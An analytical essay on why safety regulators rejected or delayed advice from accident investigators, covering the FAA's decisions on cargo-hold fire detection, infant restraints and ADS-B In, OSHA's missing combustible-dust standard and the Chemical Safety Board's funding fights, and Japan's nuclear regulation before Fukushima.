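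- Compliance would cost more than $350 million, and the rule failed the cost–benefit criteria in Executive Order 12291, which President Reagan had issued in 1981.
- The equipment would give passengers little protection against an extremely severe fire caused by an illegal shipment of powerful oxidisers, which are chemicals that feed a fire with oxygen.

The second reason was weak. An oxidiser supplies its own oxygen, so it also defeats an airtight hold, as had just happened in the Nashville fire. Even if an extinguisher could not put out such a fire, a detector would alert the pilots so that they could land. The board closed the recommendations, classing the regulator's response as unacceptable, and repeated that no fire should burn on an aircraft without the crew knowing.

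On 11 May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 took off from Miami with five boxes of chemical oxygen generators in its forward hold. A maintenance contractor had packed them without the safety caps that stop them from going off. At least one went off, and about six minutes after take-off people in the cabin shouted "fire". A few minutes later the aircraft crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

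The NTSB concluded that the aircraft would probably not have crashed if the FAA had adopted the board's 1988 advice, and it named the FAA's failure to do so as a cause. It was more confident that detectors would have helped than extinguishers, since the fire may have been too intense to put out. If the fire began before take-off, an alarm would most likely have kept the aircraft on the ground.

The board's investigators also found that FAA inspections for dangerous cargo fell from 7,593 in 1993 to 3,073 in 1995. A senior official attributed the fall to new security work and downsizing. The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office had asked for more inspectors to oversee ValuJet, which was growing quickly, but his superiors refused because a staffing model showed that he had enough.

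### How the same rule came to pass the test

In November 1996 the FAA announced that it would require detectors and extinguishers after all. It issued the rule in February 1998 and gave airlines until March 2001 to comply. This time the FAA calculated that the benefits exceeded the costs.

Its analysts counted 19 cargo fires worldwide in 20 years, or about one for every 12 million departures. Of the 1,411 people aboard the aircraft with Class D fires, 523 died. The analysts applied that death rate to future flights by American aircraft with Class D holds and valued each life at $2.7 million. For aircraft already in service, the benefits came to $230 million in present value and the costs to $193 million, a ratio of 1.19.

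All 523 deaths came from three accidents: Riyadh, ValuJet, and a 1983 Gulf Air flight on which an incendiary device killed 112 people. At least one commenter questioned whether the foreign accidents belonged in an American calculation, and the FAA answered that the same things could happen in the United States. Removing ValuJet and changing nothing else lowers the benefits from slightly more than the costs to roughly $185 million, slightly less than the costs.

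That makes the 1993 refusal look less unreasonable than it did after the crash, but it also shows that such a precise test can settle little when all the deaths come from three accidents. Other parts of the calculation had also changed. Competition among suppliers had lowered the price of refitting aircraft, and one major airline's cost estimates were well below the FAA's. The FAA now also gave weight to benefits it could not quantify, such as public confidence in flying, because a White House commission had told it to.

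Some of the evidence for the rule predated the refusal. Consumer aerosol cans had come to use flammable gas, and FAA tests reported in 1989 found that a can bursting in a burning suitcase could wreck the lining of a Class D hold. Most checked bags contained at least one can, so even a hold with no illegal cargo was at risk.

Airlines had meanwhile promised to fit smoke detectors voluntarily, but their trade association wanted five years for the full refit and estimated that a three-year deadline would cost more than $74 million extra. The FAA kept the three-year deadline. But it left smaller operators, such as charter companies, out of the rule after they objected to the cost, according to the FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations*.

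### The duty to promote aviation

Critics of the FAA had another explanation for its conduct before the crash, which was its dual mandate to promote civil aviation and regulate its safety. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 had given it both tasks, as Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* describes. In October 1996, five months after the crash, Congress passed an aviation law with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate" (U.S. Congress, *104th Congress Public Law 264*).

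The law only partly eliminated the FAA's duty to promote the industry. According to the notes in the U.S. Code (1997), the law inserted the words "safety of" before "air commerce" in the title of the section on promotion, so the FAA is now supposed to promote the safety of air commerce rather than air commerce itself. But the current version, the U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*, still instructs the FAA's administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

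There is little sign that the FAA's old duty to promote aviation caused its refusal in 1993. The FAA cited an executive order that applied across the executive branch, so an agency without that duty would have had to run the same test. The duty more plausibly explains the FAA's supervision of ValuJet, a new low-cost airline of the kind a promoter of aviation would want to succeed. The Christian Science Monitor's *ValuJet Investigation Escalates Tug of War Over Airline Safety* reported at the time that the FAA had come under heavy criticism for lax oversight of the company.

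### Child seats and the drive instead

US airlines let children under two travel free on an adult's lap. In 1995 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a suitable restraint for every infant and small child during take-off, landing and turbulence, and the White House commission made a similar recommendation in 1997. The FAA asked for public comments in 1998, and about 150 people and organisations replied, most of them in favour. The FAA dropped the idea in 2005 and explained why in *Child Restraint Systems* (2005).

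A child seat needs an aircraft seat, for which the airline would probably charge. Some parents would then drive instead of flying. Driving is much more dangerous per trip, and the whole family would be in the car. The effect of the rule on total deaths is therefore:

change in deaths = extra road deaths among families who drive − infant lives saved in the air

In a 1995 report to Congress, the Department of Transportation estimated that requiring child seats for infants on planes would save about five lives over ten years and prevent two major and four minor injuries. Six extra road deaths over that decade, among families who drove instead of flying, would therefore outweigh the lives saved. The department expected a net increase in deaths even if airlines charged infants only 25% of the full fare.

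Critics attacked the assumptions about fares and how many families would switch to driving. In 1999 the department tried again with different assumptions about who would drive and how far.

| | 1995 report | 1999 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Trips by families who stop flying | The same distance by car | Long trips cancelled or replaced by shorter ones |
| Size of those families | Average | Smaller, because one extra fare matters more to them |
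| Result | Net increase in deaths | Net increase in deaths, with less exposure to road risk |

In a 2003 paper that the FAA also relied on, medical researchers concluded that deaths of children under two would rise unless few or no families switched from flying to driving. They also calculated that, at $200 per child per round trip, the policy would cost about $1.3 billion for each death prevented, even if nobody switched.

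Dividing $1.3 billion by $200 gives 6.5 million round trips for each infant saved, so the benefit would disappear if even a small share of families drove instead. For illustration, suppose a 1,000-mile round trip by car carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone dies, somewhat less than the American average at the time. If 1.5% of the families drove, about 97,500 trips would move to the road and cause about one death. If more drove, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented. Families with infants may drive more carefully than average, but the threshold stays low for any plausible risk figure.

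The NTSB treated the FAA's argument as unproven, though it did not claim to have refuted it. Its staff reviewed the argument in *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004), and the board then voted to grade the FAA's position "Open—Unacceptable Response" and to keep child restraints on its Most Wanted list of safety improvements. The NTSB's *Summary Board Action* listed three things that could change the grade: evidence that an FAA publicity campaign had persuaded more parents to use child seats, resolution of the question about driving, or a new rule.

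The board had reason to doubt the estimates, because they all depended on a forecast of what airlines would charge and how parents would react, and nobody had tried the policy. Most major airlines had been offering half-price infant seats since 1997. Many aircraft also flew with empty seats, and the FAA itself had estimated in its work on cargo holds that only 5% of departures were fully booked. An airline could have given a restrained infant an empty seat at very little cost, leaving families no reason to drive instead. The FAA put the burden of proof on supporters of a mandate, noting that no commenter had sent data showing that it would not increase deaths.

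But the cost argument holds even if no family would drive instead. At one life saved per 6.5 million round trips, and with a life valued at the $2.7 million that the FAA had used for cargo holds, the rule's benefits would exceed its costs only if it cost less than about 42 cents per trip. The fare overstates the cost, since a family's payment for an otherwise empty seat is mostly a transfer to the airline. Even so, almost any way of running the policy would cost more than 42 cents per trip.

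The FAA's refusal is therefore the best example in American aviation of a regulator rejecting safety advice on safety grounds. On the day it withdrew the proposal, the FAA also began to allow approved child restraints designed for aircraft, which had previously needed a special exemption. It continued to recommend that every child travel in a restraint.

### Seeing other aircraft

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport near Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

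The NTSB had been recommending since 2008 that the FAA require ADS-B In, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. An aircraft with ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) Out transmits its position, and one with ADS-B In receives the positions of others, shows them to the pilots and can sound an alert. The FAA required ADS-B Out in busy airspace but left ADS-B In optional, so many cockpits could not receive the signals that aircraft owners had paid to transmit.

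The board's modelling suggests that an ADS-B receiver could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). The jet's existing collision-avoidance system worked, but it was designed not to give manoeuvring instructions so close to the ground.

The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out. The Army had security concerns about the technology, even though this was a training flight, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. Ground stations can relay the radar positions of aircraft that aren't broadcasting to cockpits with receivers, but a direct broadcast is better, so the debate since then has been about both broadcasting and receiving.

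Moving or removing the helicopter route, Route 4, might also have prevented the collision. A working group on helicopter traffic at the airport had recommended this after an earlier near miss, in which an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter. The FAA did not do so, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. After the crash, the NTSB urgently made the same request, and the FAA closed part of the route. The FAA has also stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid one another there.

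In January 2026 the board blamed the midair collision over the Potomac on systemic failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by both the FAA and the Army (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). The board's 17 February letter to the FAA also listed the heavy use of visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by looking out for them (NTSB, 2026). The full report has 378 pages, with 33 recommendations for the FAA and eight for the Army, according to AVBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*. One recommendation is to require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is already compulsory.

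The Senate had already passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025. The bill would require ADS-B In for commercial and military flights in busy airspace by the end of 2031. The Pentagon then withdrew its support because of the demands on military aircraft, and the bill fell one vote short in the House of Representatives.

The House wrote its own bill, the ALERT Act. In a February 2026 letter, the NTSB (2026) told the committees responsible that the bill would not implement many of the board's recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. The House later passed a version that would require military crews to broadcast their position except on sensitive missions. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, opposed it as too weak.

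Another dispute was about billing rather than the safety equipment itself. The House bill would stop airports from using ADS-B data to identify aircraft and bill them without the owner's consent. Airports objected to this provision in June (Ryan, 2026, *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill*), and a consumer group attacked it in August (Ryan, 2026, *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act*).

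On 17 November 2026 negotiators from the two chambers agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft, but they had not yet agreed on what to require of the armed forces (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The requirement would cover airliners, business jets and private aircraft wherever they must already carry an ADS-B transmitter. The ROTOR Act would let light private aircraft use cheaper portable receivers. Cruz said that a few details still had to be settled with the House Armed Services Committee and that he hoped to pass the bill before the end of the year. The main pilots' union wants the requirement to cover military aircraft too.

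### What best explains each refusal

The FAA's former duty to promote aviation is the weakest explanation for its refusals. The duty was still in force when the FAA refused to require fire detectors in 1993, but Congress had removed most of it nine years before the FAA gave up on requiring child seats. The NTSB's whole campaign for ADS-B In came after that.

Cost explains the first two refusals well. In both cases the FAA gave figures that outsiders could check and dispute. The cargo-hold decision depended more on luck, because the rule was close to justifying its cost and one more crash changed the result. The child-seat rule fell so far short that no single accident would have changed the decision. A regulator that wants to act before a disaster could look hardest at refusals like the cargo-hold one, where the estimate is close and the evidence consists of a few rare accidents.

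It is harder to explain why the FAA left ADS-B In receivers optional for the 17 years before the collision. Military resistance accounts for the failure of the ROTOR Act in the House, but not for those earlier years. The price of equipment also cannot explain why the FAA kept Route 4 where it was, since moving the route required no new equipment. It seems at least as likely that the FAA had grown used to the risk as that it had calculated it, and the board's finding that the FAA managed risk poorly supports this.

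There is fairly little evidence of industry pressure. Airlines contested the deadline for cargo holds and lost. Their trade association was among those that petitioned the FAA to make rules on child seats, although airlines also stood to sell more tickets if the seats became compulsory.

Slow rulemaking made all of this worse but was partly a choice. The FAA took almost five years to decide against detectors in cargo holds. After the ValuJet crash, it went from announcement to final rule in 15 months, with the same procedures and a similar test, because delay had become politically riskier. James Q. Wilson argued that safety rules pass when a disaster rouses the public. This fits both the cargo holds and ADS-B In, where the victims' families organised the event at which senators announced the November deal. Infant deaths number about one every two years and are spread over separate accidents,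 so no such group of families forms.

If Congress passes the ADS-B bill, the decision to require the equipment will no longer depend on a cost–benefit test, because an agency cannot refuse to make a rule that a statute orders. Under the Senate's deadline, the equipment would become compulsory 23 years after the NTSB first asked for it.

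## The US Chemical Safety Board and the missing dust standard

Congress modelled the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board on the NTSB. The board began work in 1998 and investigates fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial sites. It can recommend rules but not make them, so for workplace rules it has to persuade the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that writes and enforces them. By law, OSHA must tell the board within 180 days whether it will start work on a recommended rule, and give a timetable if it will or an explanation if it won't.

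In 2006 the board asked OSHA for a rule to prevent dust explosions. OSHA has still not proposed one, and the White House has since tried six times to abolish the board.

### How dust explodes

Wood, sugar, plastic, aluminium and many other solids can explode if they are ground finely enough. Fine particles have a large surface area for their weight, so oxygen reaches almost all of the material at once. Like any fire, a dust explosion needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition. The dust must also be suspended in the air, in a space enclosed enough for pressure to build.

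The first dust explosion may be small, but its blast shakes loose the dust that has settled on beams, pipes and ledges, forming a much larger cloud that the flame ignites. These secondary explosions cause much of the damage and many of the deaths. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body that writes fire standards, warns of a significant hazard when more than 1/32 of an inch of dust (0.8 mm) covers 5% of a room's surface.

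In January 2003 a dust explosion killed six people at a West Pharmaceutical Services factory in North Carolina that made rubber parts for syringes. Plastic powder had settled above a suspended ceiling, mostly in layers less than a quarter of an inch deep. The rooms below were extremely clean, and OSHA, the fire department, an insurer and an industrial hygienist had all inspected the factory without noticing the danger. Two more dust explosions that year killed seven workers in Kentucky and one in Indiana, and the board decided to study the problem nationally.

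### What the board counted and recommended

The Chemical Safety Board's *Combustible Dust Hazard Study* (2006) searched accident databases, technical literature and news reports for dust fires and explosions that harmed people or property between 1980 and 2005. It excluded coal mines and grain facilities, which had their own federal rules, as well as transport and sites such as hospitals and military bases. The Board also examined seven explosions in detail, surveyed state fire codes and held a public hearing.

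The Chemical Safety Board found 281 dust incidents, which had killed 119 workers and injured 718. The true totals were probably higher, because no agency kept statistics on dust explosions and small ones often went unrecorded. The number of recorded incidents rose in later years, but the board cautioned that this might reflect better reporting.

OSHA had issued a standard for grain facilities in 1987, and the board credited it with reducing explosions there. For other industries OSHA relied on general rules, such as those on electrical equipment and housekeeping, and on the "general duty clause", which requires employers to deal with recognised hazards. Inspectors rarely cited employers for dust hazards until after an explosion. The National Fire Protection Association had detailed dust standards, and the board concluded that following them would have prevented or lessened all three of the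 2003 explosions. But those standards were voluntary unless a state or local government wrote them into its fire code, and fire officials rarely inspected factories. The board also surveyed 140 safety data sheets for combustible powders and found that 41% did not warn of explosions.

The board therefore recommended that OSHA issue a dust standard for general industry, based on the association's standards. The standard would cover hazard assessment, engineering controls, housekeeping, building design, explosion protection, operating procedures and training. The board also recommended that OSHA run a programme of targeted inspections while it wrote the rule.

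Two board members voted against the report. One of them, Gary Visscher, thought a campaign to raise awareness would be faster and more effective than a regulation, according to *Chemical Safety Board Calls For OSHA Combustible Dust Standard* (2006). Some evidence supported his view, since workers and managers in many of the cases had not known their dust could explode. But managers at the Kentucky factory knew about the hazard and still let dangerous amounts of dust build up.

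The rule might not have passed a cost–benefit test on deaths alone. The deaths the board counted average about 4.6 a year. At $10 million a life, somewhat less than US agencies have used in recent years, preventing all of them would be worth $46 million a year. OSHA later wrote to about 30,000 workplaces in industries where such dust is common, which puts the benefit at roughly $1,500 a year per workplace. Including injuries and property damage would add a good deal to this, because the board reported that four of the explosions had each caused losses of many hundreds of millions of dollars.

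### OSHA's first reply and the Imperial Sugar explosion

OSHA began the targeted inspections in October 2007. Over the next year, each of its 90 area offices had to inspect one workplace picked at random from a list.

On 7 February 2008, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia. The company had recently enclosed a conveyor belt beneath its silos, which let dust collect inside until something ignited it. Secondary explosions then spread through the building. The explosions killed 14 workers and injured 36, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023).

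A month later, OSHA's head, Edwin Foulke, told Congress that existing standards would protect workers if employers followed them (Foulke 2008, *Statement of Edwin G. Foulke, Jr*). Inspectors had found 109 violations of those standards in 51 inspections under the new programme. He said a new standard would also work only if employers obeyed it, and that OSHA would consider further rules if its investigations showed the current ones were inadequate.

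Foulke had counted 17 standards that applied to dust, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Not Issuing Combustible Dust Standard Anytime Soon* (2008), and OSHA's instructions to inspectors listed more than 25. In *Combustible Dust Explosion and Fire Prevention Act of 2008* (2008), the House Committee on Education and Labor objected that most of these standards did nothing to teach employers how to prevent a dust explosion. The committee noted that OSHA had written the housekeeping standard to stop people from slipping and tripping, and that the relevant passage required only that workplaces and floors be clean. Inspectors applied the 1/32-inch threshold when they enforced the standard, but the text did not include that figure.

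The hidden dust at West Pharmaceutical Services supports the committee's position. The fire association's standard contained a specific instruction to seal spaces that cleaners could not reach, although a lawyer for the US Chamber of Commerce testified that nobody could have known in advance that dust would collect above the ceiling.

OSHA sent the board its first substantive reply on 27 March 2008, more than ten months after the legal deadline. Foulke wrote that OSHA "continues to consider this recommendation" and preferred to combine education with enforcement of existing rules. He deferred the decision, neither promising a rule nor refusing one. The committee's bill would have required an interim standard within 90 days and a final one within 18 months, but it never became law.

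Even if OSHA had promptly accepted the recommendation in 2006, it probably would not have issued a rule in time for Imperial Sugar. The explosion came only 15 months after the recommendation, and the board itself had expected the rulemaking to be lengthy. Starting the inspections earlier might have helped, but with one inspection per office, any particular refinery was unlikely to be inspected.

### A rulemaking that never produced a proposal

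In April 2009, three months after President Obama took office, OSHA announced that it would write a dust standard. It asked the public for information that October, held four stakeholder meetings and convened a group of experts in May 2011. Before it could propose a rule, it had to consult a panel about the effects on small businesses, but the panel never met. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Rulemaking Watch*, OSHA planned the panel for April 2011 and then rescheduled it eight times, the last time for October 2016.

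The board repeated its request for a dust standard in September 2009, urging OSHA to proceed quickly. After iron dust caused three incidents in 2011 at the Hoeganaes plant in Tennessee, killing five workers in all, the board asked OSHA to include metal dusts in the standard and publish a proposal within a year. In July 2013, the Chemical Safety Board's *Staff Evaluation Summaries* (2013) noted that more than six years had passed since the first recommendation, and the board voted to grade OSHA's response to all four dust recommendations "Open—Unacceptable Response". ISHN reported that the board left them open because OSHA officials had indicated they might still act.

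OSHA adopted other parts of the board's advice. It trained inspectors, expanded the targeted programme to about 300 inspections a year, and added combustible dust to its rules on chemical warnings. The National Law Review saw these measures as alternatives to a slow, uncertain rulemaking that had made little progress since 2011. OSHA was also working on other rules, including one on beryllium, a toxic metal. A dust standard would have been unusually broad, since the incidents in the board's study involved food, wood, metals, plastics and coal in 44 states. These are plausible reasons for the delay, but they don't explain why OSHA kept announcing dates for a panel it did not convene.

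### How much the two-for-one order explains

President Trump signed the two-for-one order on 30 January 2017. The board dates OSHA's withdrawal of the dust rule to 30 March, but the Department of Labor did not release the agenda recording it until 20 July. Between those two dates, on 31 May, dust explosions at the Didion corn mill in Wisconsin killed five workers and injured 14.

OSHA attributed the withdrawal to "resource constraints and other priorities". The National Law Review noted that OSHA gave the same reason for all 16 actions it removed, including rules on infectious diseases and on violence against healthcare workers. Safety+Health reported that the number of OSHA rules on the agenda fell from 30 to 14, and quoted the administration's aim of "reducing unnecessary regulatory burden". That autumn the Department of Labor described its 23 deregulatory items as consistent with the two-for-one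 order.

The order probably contributed to the withdrawal. A standard covering so many industries would have been expensive to offset, and OSHA would have needed staff both to find rules to repeal and to write the new one. But the dust rule was still at the earliest stage in OSHA's *Fall 2016 The Regulatory Plan and the Unified Agenda* (2016), so OSHA had not yet proposed a text with costs to offset. An administration that wanted fewer rules could also have dropped it without the order.

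The two-for-one order cannot explain why OSHA had no dust standard when the order was issued. OSHA had deferred the recommendation under President Bush and worked on it for almost eight years under President Obama, with no two-for-one rule in either period. OSHA also did not resume work after President Biden revoked the order in January 2021, which suggests that offsets were not the main obstacle. In November 2023 the board found no dust rule on OSHA's agenda or its list of long-term actions.

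The small-business panel, an older requirement meant to limit burdens on small firms, had some effect, since the rule stalled there. But the panel alone cannot explain years of delay, because the law gives it only 60 days to report. OSHA's limited capacity and its choice of other priorities seem to explain more, and the reason the agency gave in 2017, though boilerplate, may have been partly true.

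In December 2023 the board replaced its four dust recommendations with a single broader one, which has 13 required elements instead of the original seven (Chemical Safety Board, *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2023). The board now lists the Imperial Sugar recommendation as "Closed—Reconsidered/Superseded", although OSHA never carried it out. The new recommendation came from the Didion investigation, which is weaker evidence for a general standard than Imperial Sugar because the 1987 grain standard already covered dry corn mills. The board still criticised gaps in the regulations.

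The board repeated its request in February 2026, when OSHA had not begun work on a rule, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board renews call for OSHA standard on combustible dust*. Any such rule would now fall under the ten-for-one order.

### Proposals to abolish the board

The White House first proposed to stop funding the board in 2017, and its fiscal 2027 budget was the sixth to do so. *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that the president cannot close the board himself because a statute established it. He has instead asked Congress to give it no money.

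Congress refused the first five requests. For fiscal 2019, a Senate committee unanimously approved $11 million, the same as the year before, and stressed the importance of independent investigations (Safety+Health's *Senate joins House in approving budget for CSB*). For fiscal 2026, the House initially wanted to cut the budget to $8.2 million, while the Senate wanted to keep it at $14.4 million. They settled on $14 million in January 2026, in a spending bill that the House passed 397 to 28 (Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*).

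A House subcommittee proposed $8.2 million again for fiscal 2027. On 26 May 2026, a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster* reported that former board members warned the cut would hamper the investigation. Eight days after the disaster, the full committee restored the $14 million. Longview may have influenced the vote, but Congress had rejected the same cut a few months earlier without a disaster of that size. In July, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, whose district includes Longview, asked the Senate to match the House figure (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board* (2026)).

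The White House's main argument against the board is that it duplicates the work of other agencies. Its budget cited "more than adequate capabilities" at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), and the White House has made the same argument about OSHA. It has also objected that the board produces "unprompted studies" and proposes regulations it has no power to enforce, as quoted in Ludwig's *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (2026).

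The second objection is more serious. A regulator that investigates an accident can act on what it learns, and it must justify any rule it makes, including the cost. The board can recommend the same rule for 20 years without having to issue it or justify it. Its dust recommendations could even support the case for abolishing the board, since two decades of advice to OSHA did not produce a standard.

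In WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026), Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, answered the charge that the board duplicates other agencies' work. OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency mainly look for violations of existing rules, while the board also looks for causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue, poor maintenance and changes of management. A regulator could do that work, but it would have to judge its own rules. In 2008 OSHA's head defended existing standards as sufficient, and without the board's study Congress would have had much less evidence against that claim.

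The board's advice also reaches companies and trade associations, which can act on it without a regulation. By February 2016, the recommendation to OSHA was the only one from the Imperial Sugar investigation still open, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Only One CSB Imperial Sugar Recommendation Still Open* (2016). If a life is valued at $10 million, preventing one or two deaths a year would be worth as much as the board's budget. That is a small number for a body that investigates disasters on the scale of Longview, though a full comparison would include what companies spend following its advice.

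Closing the board would stop its advice altogether, but the evidence that the White House wants to silence it is mixed. The complaint about unprompted studies is an objection to the advice itself, and would rule out work like the dust study, which went well beyond the three accidents that led to it. But the proposals to close the board began in 2017 as part of a wider effort to shrink the government, so they are not retaliation for its criticism in 2026, when it called the administration's plan to loosen rules on chemical accidents "a significant step backwards".

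Vacancies can also weaken the board, even if it keeps its budget. The president nominates its members, and in January 2026 only two remained, too few for a quorum. The board still publishes advice. In a video about three industrial disasters of 2019, its chair, Steve Owens, urges chemical companies to install equipment that lets workers shut off leaks from a safe distance. Its director of recommendations calls for federal rules requiring that equipment (Processing Magazine's *CSB urges chemical plants to expand remote isolation equipment use*).

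## Japan's nuclear regulator inside the industry ministry

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A tsunami more than 15 metres high then flooded most of the plant's backup power equipment. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down, and more than 110,000 people left their homes. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated three years earlier that a wave of 15.7 metres could reach the site.

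The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. METI therefore had a dual mandate, much as the FAA did until 1996. But no burden-reduction rule or cost–benefit test prevented the government from acting on the warnings.

### What the two safety bodies could do

Japan created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001. NISA examined reactor designs and inspected plants, and its officials could spend other parts of their careers in the bureau of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) that promoted the nuclear industry.

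The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) was outside METI. It could look into how NISA regulated and send recommendations to ministries through the prime minister. It also wrote guides that NISA consulted when examining reactors, but the privately run Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) describes these guides as weak because they were only the NSC's internal rules. The NSC could not punish an operator even if it found one breaking the law.

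The NSC did not always resist NISA either. In 2006 it began revising its guide on nuclear emergencies to match international standards, and discussed adding a zone for precautionary action close to each plant. It left the zone out after "coordination" with NISA, according to the government-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012).

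When the NSC tightened a guide, NISA could ask operators to check their existing plants against it, a process known as a back-check, but it had no legal power to make those plants meet the new standard.

### The estimate of 15.7 metres

A tsunami a little over 6 metres high would stop Fukushima Daiichi from removing heat from its reactors. One that rose above 10 metres, the ground level at four of the six reactors, would enter the buildings and could cut off both AC power and the batteries. Engineers call such a threshold a cliff edge, because a slightly higher wave does far more damage.

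TEPCO had four main estimates of the highest wave, which appear in the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) and in a study of the company by Okuyama (2026), *TEPCO and its governance*:

| Basis of the estimate | Wave height | Did TEPCO design for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean tsunami of 1960, used for the original licences | 3.1 m | Yes |
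| Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method of 2002 | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | Yes |
| Jogan tsunami of 869, calculated in 2008 | More than 9 m | No |
| Government earthquake evaluation of 2002, calculated in 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | No |

The civil engineers' method relied on tsunamis with good historical records, and it assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima. In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a scientific advisory body, concluded that a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima.

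NISA at first responded by asking TEPCO to simulate such a tsunami, but the company declined, according to court testimony by Shuji Kawahara, then head of NISA's earthquake safety team (The Japan Times, 2018). TEPCO did not do the calculation until 2008.

In 2006, NISA and several utilities held a study session prompted by the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Participants recognised that a 14-metre wave could flood the turbine buildings at Fukushima and disable power equipment, according to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in ’06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012). TEPCO (2012) later insisted that its own work on the subject in 2006 was only a training exercise for third-year employees.

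In its new earthquake guide of September 2006, the NSC told operators to consider even very unlikely tsunamis, and NISA asked them to check their existing plants against the guide. TEPCO's civil engineers decided that they had to use the 2002 evaluation, and in spring 2008 a subsidiary calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. The engineers began to plan a seawall and a breakwater.

On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the evaluation, and to keep the existing design height until the society finished. The engineers' group manager saw this as "buying time". Another manager, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he had thought defences against such a wave were unrealistic, and that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

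The delay made other work harder. In 2009 the engineers wanted a joint team to look at the whole plant, but a colleague asked how suppliers could design equipment without knowing the height of the wave, which was unknown only because Muto had sent the question away for study.

TEPCO has defended the decision, calling the 2008 calculation hypothetical because nobody had established where and how such an earthquake would begin off the Fukushima coast (Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*). That is a reason to doubt the exact figure, but the engineers had little doubt that they would still need some defences after further study.

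Okuyama, citing a criminal judgment, reports that by the end of 2010 some TEPCO engineers may have put the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres at slightly less than 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, the chance over 40 years of operation is about 0.4%. Designers commonly ignored events with a yearly chance below 1 in a million, and this estimate was nearly 100 times that threshold. TEPCO's published accident probabilities were far lower, at 1.0 to 1.5 containment failures per 100 million years of operation, but they left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

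TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. NISA can't be blamed for ignoring the figure before then, but in 2002 it had let TEPCO refuse to do the calculation.

### The Jogan tsunami

NISA knew a lot about the Jogan tsunami, which struck the same coast in 869 and killed about 1,000 people. In 2008 researchers at a government institute modelled the tsunami from the sand it had left inland. TEPCO received a draft of their paper that year and used the model to calculate waves of more than 9 metres.

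In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert from the same institute, raised Jogan at a NISA panel that was reviewing TEPCO's interim back-check report. He asked why the company had not mentioned it and called the omission "unacceptable", according to the Associated Press (2012). A TEPCO executive rebuffed him. NISA later declared the plant safe, according to an article carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

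NISA could defer Okamura's advice because the interim report covered earthquakes and left tsunamis for the final report. In July 2009 it approved the interim report on the understanding that TEPCO would respond to the results of research on Jogan, but it set no date for this. TEPCO had not submitted a final report when the tsunami came.

TEPCO showed NISA its calculations based on the Jogan tsunami in August and September 2009, and NISA did not ask for any construction work. The company then surveyed the coast for sand left by the tsunami and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. Research in 2010 suggested that a reassessment of tsunami risk in the region would take another two or three years. But the scientist responsible for it, Yuichi Namegaya, told the Associated Press that the danger was already evident and only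 its extent was uncertain.

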